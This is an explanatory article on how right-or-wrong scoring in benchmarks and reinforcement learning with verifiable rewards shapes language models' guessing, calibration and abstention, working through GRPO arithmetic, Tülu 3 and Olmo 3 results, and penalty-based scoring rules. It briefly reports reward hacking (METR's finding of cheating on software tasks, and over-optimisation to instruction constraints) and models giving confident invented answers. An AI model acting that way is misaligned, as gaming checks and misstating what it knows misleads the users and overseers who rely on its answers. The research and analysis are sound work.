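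The team used the scores to choose between versions that differed only by chance. It fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. The three runs averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the highest-scoring one. During reinforcement learning, it tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and released the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best overall results on MATH and IFEval.

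Choosing training data by benchmark score can also favour data that helps with little except the benchmark. Lambert and colleagues added and removed datasets over several rounds to improve the skills on which their model scored poorly. The data they added included synthetic examples for mathematics, coding and instruction following. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on IFEval with these examples and 53.6% without them. The team also wrote a similar test with 52 new constraints and did not look at its results during development. On that test the model scored 17.6% with the examples and 18.0% without them, so the examples had taught it IFEval's own constraints but almost nothing about following new ones.

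A habit that suits one benchmark can also spread to other questions. The Tülu 3 models often wrote mathematics in LaTeX, the typesetting language of MATH's answers, even on a test that didn't call for it. Lambert and colleagues found that this often interfered with the models' reasoning. Guessing could spread the same way, although their experiment didn't test for that.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also used human judgement. They fine-tuned their 32-billion-parameter model at four learning rates, which control the size of each training update, and used benchmark scores to find the best candidates. They then read each candidate's responses to a set of "vibe-test" questions. The final fine-tuned model was a weighted average of two checkpoints. Accuracy scoring gives a confident invention the same mark as an abstention. Someone reading the responses may notice the invention,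 so this step could offset some of the pressure to guess.

The differences between candidates are often small. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares three methods of adjusting the mix of mathematics, logic and science questions during reinforcement learning. Over 12 matched seeds, the methods beat a fixed mix by 0.16 to 0.61 points on average, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. In the earlier example, abstaining on the least certain tenth of the questions lowered a model's score by 3 points, about five times the largest of these gains. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore probably reject a candidate that abstained this often, even if it would have matched the others by answering every question.

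The two Allen Institute reports are good evidence that developers choose models this way, but they don't list abstention rates in their stage-by-stage results, so we can't tell from them how much this practice reduces abstention.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a binary reward assigned by a program. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in 2024, when they made the method one stage in training Tülu 3, a general assistant. Other researchers had already used it to train models in mathematics.

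For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, their reward $v(x,y)$ is 10 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's probabilities $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[v(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct answer makes no difference to abstention, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both still earn 0. Only a response that reached the length limit without finishing earned less, losing 10 points.

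The training set had 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could check. After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%. The 405-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH problems in this stage, and its MATH score rose from 59.9% to 67.3%.

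In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek brought the method much wider attention with R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Ettinger and colleagues report results that give indirect evidence of R1's strength on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 70.3% on the 2024 problems, while Qwen 2.5, a general model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 15.7%.

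By 2026 researchers were using RLVR as the standard comparison for new methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests a more elaborate, rubric-based reward on questions about images. Across three sets of training data, RLVR averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the benchmarks, and the rubric reward averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points suggests that RLVR is a strong baseline, at least when judged by benchmark scores.

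### Eight answers to one question

The training program still has to turn rewards into changes in the model. Lambert and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, avoids training this second model by replacing its prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same question. Ettinger and colleagues built their training method on GRPO.

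Suppose the model attempts a difficult mathematics problem eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Two responses are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The checker gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each of the other six responses, so the mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433.$$

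GRPO then calculates an advantage $A_i$ for each response by subtracting the mean from its reward $r_i$ and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

| Response | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

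Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Clipping limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. With a 20% limit, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 50% to 60% improves the training objective, but raising it further does not.

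In this kind of training, declining to answer earns a raw reward of 0, but subtracting the mean turns that 0 into −0.58, so the update makes "I don't know" less likely. Ravikumar's claim that no reward signal affects the decision to decline is therefore true only of the raw reward.

Training favors guessing over abstaining here, even though wrong answers also get −0.58. The model chooses whether to attempt the problem before it produces an answer, so the abstention should be compared with the average attempt. The seven attempts have an average advantage of about +0.08, while the abstention has −0.58. In any group that contains both a right answer and an abstention, the abstention gets a negative advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the attempts must be positive on average. This fits a result in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), where a model almost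 never abstained after training with a binary reward, even though its prompt allowed it to.

If none of the eight responses is right, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. No response differs from the mean, so the group provides no signal. The same happens if all eight are right. Ettinger and colleagues remove both kinds of group and sample more questions to replace them.

The pressure to guess depends on how often guesses succeed. GPT-5-mini was right on roughly 9% of the SimpleQA questions that it answered only when told to guess. At that rate, about 53% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one right answer, compared with about 2% for random guesses at a birthday. Binary reward would rarely directly teach a model to invent birthdays, but it also would not teach the model to say "I don't know" when asked for one.

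Some variants of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation. Ettinger and colleagues leave it out because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one of eight responses is right, its advantage is +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it. If four are right, each right response gets +1.00 with the division and +0.50 without. Dropping the division therefore reduces the relative weight of a single lucky success, but wrong answers and abstentions still get the same advantage as each other, which is −0.25 in the original example.

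Lucky guesses are common in multiple-choice training. Eight random guesses at a four-option question would produce two right answers on average, and the update would reinforce both. A random guess earns the reward five times as often with two options as with ten. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options per question. Six options worked best, with an average accuracy of 66.1%, but the average over all five versions was only slightly lower, at 65.3%.

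### Why developers use binary rewards

A binary reward, like a binary benchmark, saves human labour because a program does the marking, but the computing is still expensive. Ettinger and colleagues extended the training of their 32-billion-parameter model by 21 days on 224 graphics processors. At the $2 per processor-hour they assume, the extension cost about $226,000.

Style also has less effect on the score when a checker compares final answers. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second language model trained on people's preferences to score responses, and it may give a response a high score for a confident tone or a longer explanation. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, results on GSM8K were worse than with the verifiable reward alone, and the average over all benchmarks was noisier.

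A program can still reward the wrong thing, as it did in the cheating that METR found in software tasks. When Lambert and colleagues reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model moved further and its average benchmark score usually fell. They also found cases in which the model over-optimised for the constraints in its instructions.

The strongest argument for binary reward is that it improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. Ettinger and colleagues' results for their 32-billion-parameter model show gains in mathematics and instruction following, but losses elsewhere:

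| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred chat responses) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The gain in programming was small, and the large gain on IFBench came after training on similar constraints. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the fall on PopQA came from more wrong answers, more abstentions or both. The gains also can't all be attributed to binary reward, because about a fifth of the 104,869 training prompts were general chat, for which a language model scored each response between 0 and 1. For programming, the team tried both an all-or-nothing reward and one equal to the share of tests passed. The Tülu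 3 results are smaller but isolate the effect of binary reward better, because every prompt in that stage had a right-or-wrong check.

### Preferences and sample answers

In training on human preferences, a wrong answer and an abstention can earn different rewards. The difference between a reward model's scores for two responses determines how likely it considers each to be the preferred one:

$$\Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}},$$

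where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores. If "I don't know" scores one point more than an invented date, the model predicts that people would choose it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then favour the abstention over the invention. Mohamadi and colleagues point out, however, that preference training can also treat abstention as unhelpful.

Preference training can be done without judging individual answers. For direct preference optimisation, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer in each pair from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model is usually better, so the pairs are useful on average, but in some the preferred answer may be wrong and the rejected one right.

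Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce sample responses. It uses no reward, but right-or-wrong marks can still affect which samples are included. For some of their programming data, Ettinger and colleagues generated up to 16 responses to each prompt and used software tests to keep the correct ones. A response saying that the model couldn't solve the problem would have failed those tests, so the model would not have been trained on it.

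Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline. Lambert and colleagues' fine-tuning data included 10,983 requests that an assistant should not simply carry out, some because they lack necessary information and some because they have no definite answer. Later training can weaken or strengthen this behaviour. The safety score of their 8-billion-parameter model, which depends mostly on refusing harmful requests, fell from 93.1 after fine-tuning to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, however, rose from 65.3 to 83.6 during reinforcement learning.

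## What happens to calibration and abstention in post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training makes models overconfident predates the wide use of binary rewards. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, before and after reinforcement learning. The usual summary of such a comparison is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

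$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

GPT-4's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning to 7.4 after it. However, the reward in that training came mainly from a model of human preferences, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of right-or-wrong scoring. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, which is well calibrated on MMLU after pre-training, while its post-trained versions are clearly overconfident.

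A model's calibration error can rise without its confidence losing any information about which answers are right. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, and 99% to answers that are right 80% of the time. Its confidence is too high, but it still ranks the answers that are more likely to be right above the others. A developer could correct much of this overconfidence by dividing the model's internal scores by one constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. AUROC measures the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

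Moon compared training stages in four open recipes and found that the damage to calibration was mostly repairable. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 0.093 higher after preference optimisation than after supervised fine-tuning, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon fitted a temperature at each stage, the calibration errors of the two stages differed by at most 0.015. Preference optimisation doesn't train on binary correctness, so binary reward can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

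### Confident errors across the stages of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is useful here because its developers released a version after every stage, and the last stage used a binary reward. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter versions 22,267 trivia questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column below follows from the other two.

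| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained Llama 3.1 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference optimisation | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After binary reward | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

If the model were calibrated, at most 5% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence or more would be wrong. The pre-trained model meets that standard, but the final one doesn't. However, about 70% of the rise in confident errors came before the binary reward was introduced, and the last stage added many more confident right answers than confident wrong ones.

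The binary stage also contained no trivia, so any effect on trivia must have come from training on mathematics and instruction following. Since nobody gave the same model the same extra training with a different reward, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of more training.

Part of the overall rise in confident errors comes from chat formatting. Huang and colleagues tested three post-trained models with the usual chat formatting and with the plain prompts they used for the pre-trained versions. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before post-training. The post-trained version made 1,630 with chat formatting and 864 without it, so removing the formatting eliminated about half of the increase. It eliminated about 85% of the increase for the Llama model and about two-thirds for Qwen3-8B. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that changes to the model's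 parameters account for most of the effect, although confident errors still increased in all three models without the formatting.

The exact multiples also call for caution, because the paper's figures differ between tables. The number of confident errors by pre-trained Mistral-7B is 97 in one table, 63 in another and 186 in a third. For Qwen3-8B, the increase after post-training is 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another.

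### Same questions, different training

A binary reward can push confidence to extremes even when a model has a good estimate of the odds. Suppose a prompt asks a model whether its own answer is correct, and answers of that kind are right 60% of the time. If the model replies "yes" with probability $q$, its expected binary reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. Supervised fine-tuning instead minimises $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q = 0.6$. The first method teaches the model to give the likelier verdict every time, and the second teaches it to report the odds.

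An experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) in *Know When You're Wrong* fits this calculation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B with three methods, using the same questions and 1,600 steps. The questions covered reading, common sense, news, trivia and mathematics, and some asked the model to judge whether an answer was right. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for trivia and mathematics, of "yes" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

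| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO with binary reward | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

On trivia questions after binary reward, one group of answers had an average confidence of 1% but was right 44% of the time, and another had an average confidence of 96% but was right 67% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, a group with an average confidence of 46% was right 44% of the time, and a group with an average confidence of 64% was right 64% of the time.

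Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and preference optimisation made confidence less reliable. Both did much worse than supervised fine-tuning. Relative to the starting model, however, both reduced calibration error, and only preference optimisation made the confidence ranking worse. They attribute the reductions to higher accuracy, which automatically narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. That explanation is reasonable, but the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much damage the first round of training with binary reward does.

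A closer test keeps reinforcement learning and changes only the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) does this with three small models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B). The models were most overconfident when rewarded only for correctness, and less so when the reward also scored how accurate their confidence was. The trend was similar across the models and datasets. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, while adding a score for confidence to the reward improves it.

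This is the best evidence that the reward itself matters, but it concerns only the fact that binary reward ignores confidence. A study of confidence reports doesn't test whether giving no credit for abstaining makes a model abstain less.

A model's confidence can still be useful after reinforcement learning. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs. On mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning early. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence over a whole chain of reasoning, which helps in choosing among several answers to the same problem. Using that confidence to choose an answer beat a majority vote by 6.1 points.

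### Abstention on unanswerable questions

Evidence about abstention comes mostly from questions that nobody could answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition mathematics with a binary reward. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models also abstained less, ending at 0% or 1%.

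They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned 1. One altered problem describes consecutive whole numbers but omits the original's statement that they start from 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training with the altered problems, it replied that it didn't know.

With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But its accuracy on answerable problems fell, from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on problems from a 2023 competition. Some of the altered training problems were probably faulty, because a manual check of 300 found that only about 87% were really unanswerable.

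The fall from 30% to 8% is a before-and-after comparison, with no group that received a different reward on the same problems. The second experiment kept the scores at 1 and 0 but changed the data so that abstaining was the right answer to some questions, as in SQuAD 2.0. The result still helps explain the cause, because it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to suppress abstention and that the effect depends on whether abstaining is ever rewarded.

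In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A typical question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine the dog needs, without giving its weight. They found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

That figure is weak evidence about binary reward. It is an average over two pairs of models. In each pair, one model is a general assistant and the other is a version of it with further training for reasoning. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, got that further training from written examples of reasoning, without reinforcement learning. If binary reward affected them, it did so indirectly, by shaping the model that wrote the examples.

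The Tülu 3 versions provide a more relevant comparison. Abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question rose through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then fell after the stage with binary reward. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results for the 70-billion-parameter versions. The decline is what we would expect from the incentive, although again no comparison group was trained on the same prompts with a different reward. For questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, as with the dog's weight, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the sample conversations included few such questions.

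Together with Huang and colleagues' results, this means that preference optimisation made Tülu 3 more confident in its wrong answers to trivia and also more likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Confidence and abstention need to be measured separately, because measuring only one would make that stage look either simply harmful or simply helpful. Neither benchmark of unanswerable questions tests whether a model says it doesn't know when the answer is known to other people.

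Reasoning may also reduce abstention without any change to the model. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy increased, while its abstention stayed flat or fell. Ravikumar describes a related 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made a model more likely to call software tools that it didn't have. Turning on reasoning through the prompt also made such calls more likely, and binary reward can't explain that increase because it occurred without training.

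### Whether binary reward narrows the range of answers

If training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, it should make the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. It could also stop the model from producing some right answers at all. Yue and colleagues raised the second possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

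Training can eliminate solutions that the model rarely finds while making its common solutions more reliable. Accuracy on a single attempt then rises, but pass@k falls when k is large.

Two replies dispute the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) argues that a model given many attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be right, the trained model kept its lead. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and found that it could solve some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

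The replies weaken the claim that binary reward can't teach a model anything new, but they don't contradict the narrower observation that it concentrates probability. Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token of each answer in Tülu 3. Entropy is lower when the model favours fewer options. It fell from 3.63 to 2.15 over the two stages before binary reward, then to 1.94 in the binary stage, so by this measure too, most of the concentration came before binary reward.

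### Other explanations of overconfidence

People may prefer confident answers, and a reward model trained on their choices would then favour a confident tone. The GPT-4 result and Moon's comparison are both compatible with this. However, preference optimisation can produce overconfidence even if people have no such preference. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and its objective puts no limit on the gap. Huang and colleagues tested this by limiting the gap when they trained Mistral-7B over several passes through the data, which reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary preference optimisation. Neither method used a binary reward, so this is fairly direct evidence that overconfidence has a cause separate from right-or-wrong scoring.

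A reward can teach a model when to abstain only if something inside the model distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. Huang and colleagues tested for this by training a simple classifier on the internal activations of Mistral-7B, using 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones. After extended preference optimisation, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80 in the middle and late layers, about the same as before. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models give solutions to problems even when their internal states indicate that none exists. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer.

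Together these results suggest that models have some information about which of their answers are right but fail to use it. The information is imperfect, since an AUROC of 0.8 means the classifier ranks a wrong answer above a right one about a fifth of the time. Even a well-designed reward would therefore leave some confident errors.

Pre-training leaves many rare facts poorly learned, which helps explain why models make errors but not why they make them confidently. On the obscure questions in PopQA, the correct first token had a median rank of 42 among Mistral-7B's options when the model was confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, the median rank was 6. Pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B got nearly 10,000 of the 22,267 questions wrong, but only 38 of those answers were confident in the main comparison. The chat version made 596 confident errors.

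### Lower hallucination rates under the same benchmarks

The strongest objection to the causal claim is that hallucination rates have fallen while binary benchmarks remained dominant. If binary scoring determined how often a model guesses, this should not have happened. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of false claims in gpt-5-thinking's responses was 65% lower than in those of its predecessor, o3, on prompts like those ChatGPT users send. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini also made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, mainly because it abstained far more often.

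Developers facing the same benchmarks have also made different choices about abstention. In Epoch AI's results, Claude and Gemini models declined to answer at very different rates, so binary scoring evidently leaves developers a great deal of freedom.

Some of the improvement is compatible with the incentive, because a model can make fewer errors by knowing more, which binary scoring rewards, instead of by abstaining more, which it penalises. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on SimpleQA was close to gpt-5-thinking-mini's, although it attempted nearly every question. The improvement has also not been steady. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports hallucination rates on PersonQA, a test about public figures, of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. More reinforcement learning is one possible reason for the rise, but the three models differ in size and much else.

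Models still make many false claims on harder tests. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, reports a hallucination rate of about 30% for its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Low error rates on short questions therefore don't show that the problem is solved. The HalluHard result doesn't show that binary scoring is responsible for the remaining errors, because long conversations also test whether a model represents its sources correctly.

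The falling rates therefore rule out the claim that binary benchmarks force models to hallucinate. We can't tell whether they would have fallen further under different scoring, because nobody has observed the same developers working with different benchmarks.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers would need to start with copies of one model that had never had reinforcement learning. They would first teach every copy to say "I don't know" on some questions, because a reward can't reinforce or discourage a reply that the model never produces. One group of copies would then train on binary reward. A second would train on the same reward, except that an abstention would earn 0.3. The questions, the algorithm, the number of updates and the penalty for moving away from the starting model would stay the same. A third group would train for equally long on a reward unrelated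 to correctness, such as one for following a format, to measure the effect of further training alone.

The researchers should vary how they choose checkpoints separately from the training signal. For each group, they could select one checkpoint by accuracy and another by a score that gives credit for abstaining. This would separate the effect of training on right-or-wrong scores from the effect of choosing models by them. Each combination would need several random seeds, since Tülu 3's fine-tuning runs differed noticeably by chance alone.

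The test should include ordinary factual questions and unanswerable ones, with prompts that don't mention scoring. The researchers would record right answers, wrong answers, abstentions, calibration error and AUROC, then repeat the factual questions with an instruction to guess. If binary reward suppresses abstention, the copies trained with it should give more wrong answers than the other copies when not told to guess, even where the groups do equally well when told to guess. If preference training or chat formatting is the main cause of overconfidence, changing the reward should have little effect on it, but adding a preference stage or chat formatting to the same copies should increase it substantially.

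## Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers

Under binary scoring a wrong guess costs nothing, so the simplest remedy is to deduct points for it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, where $L$ is the error penalty. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected mark for giving it is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-L) = p - L(1-p).$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this quantity is above 0. Rearranging gives the correctness threshold $t$:

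$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. Binary scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is 0. The penalty $L$ that produces a threshold $t$ is $L = t/(1-t)$. OpenAI's September 2025 preprint gives this formula but misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks, by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns $t$, so answering again pays when $p > t$. Kalai and colleagues convert a mark $s$ on this scale to the penalty scale with

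$$s' = \frac{s-t}{1-t},$$

which turns 1 into 1, $t$ into 0 and 0 into $-t/(1-t) = -L$. The conversion shifts and stretches every mark in the same way, so it never changes which of two models ranks higher. It does change how large the gap between them looks. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that always abstains scores 0.9 on the abstention-reward scale and a perfect model scores 1, so a lead of 0.2 on the penalty scale shrinks to 0.02.

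Moon credits Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition with showing that it is best to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties.

A model's total score is above 0 only if the share of its answers that are right is above $t$. A negative score at a penalty of 3 therefore means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, and that it would have scored higher by never answering. This can happen even when a model follows the rule, if its confidence is too high. If it assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right but only 60% of them are, it will answer at a penalty of 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

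### Penalties in human exams

OpenAI's preprint lists several exams that penalise wrong answers or give partial credit for leaving a question blank. They include India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America. The American SAT, AP and GRE tests used to do the same. The instructions state the rule, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

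A common deduction on a multiple-choice question with $k$ options is $1/(k-1)$. A blind guess then earns, on average,

$$\frac{1}{k} - \frac{k-1}{k}\times\frac{1}{k-1} = 0.$$

Putting $L = 1/(k-1)$ into the threshold formula gives $t = 1/k$, which is the chance that a random guess is right. With five options, the deduction is a quarter of a point and the threshold is 20%. A candidate who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of guessing correctly among the other four, and gains about 0.06 points on average by guessing, even though the guess will usually be wrong.

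The deduction therefore removes the benefit of random guessing, but it doesn't discourage answers that are probably wrong. It would do even less on questions without listed options. Someone guessing a birthday chooses among 365 dates, so the neutral deduction would be 1/364 of a point, and a model would gain on average by naming any date that seemed slightly more likely than the rest. An evaluator who wants to discourage confident falsehoods has to base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer does, not on the number of options.

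### F-score, net score and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA's F-score contains no explicit penalty, but it still implies a threshold. If a model attempts $m$ of $n$ questions and gets $R$ right, the harmonic mean of its accuracy and its accuracy on attempted questions simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2R}{n+m}.$$

Attempting one more question, with probability $p$ of being right, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator. This raises the score when $p > R/(n+m)$, which is half the model's F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.3 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right, while one with 0.9 needs more than 45%. The threshold is lowest for weak models, which have the most to guess about, and it never exceeds 50%.

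| Scoring rule | Threshold above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 |
| Deduction of 1/3 on four-option questions | 25% |
| F-score | Half the model's F-score |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 50% |
| Penalty 3 | 75% |
| Penalty 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues consider the 50% threshold of Anthropic's net score unsuitable for some uses but arguably better than the usual threshold of 0.

Artificial Analysis also deducts a full point for each wrong answer in a large test of knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not by how much. A language model then gives one of four grades. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the key is 24.8 million Btu per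 short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and $a$ abstentions, the index is

$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

It runs from −100 to 100, and a partially correct answer earns the same 0 as an abstention.

In the first results, from late 2025, wrong answers carried a penalty of 1 point and only three of 36 models scored above 0. A model that refused every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 had a higher accuracy, 39%, but scored about −10 because it gave so many wrong answers. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point, which would raise the score of a model that answers everything and gets half of it right from 0 to 25.

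Their hallucination rate needs careful reading, because it is not the share of all answers that are false. It is

$$\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In April 2026 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. A reader could easily take this to mean that 86% of its answers were false. It means that GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the other 43% of questions, which is about 37% of the whole test. Its index was therefore about 20. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, so its error rate over the whole test must have been lower than GPT-5.5's whatever its accuracy.

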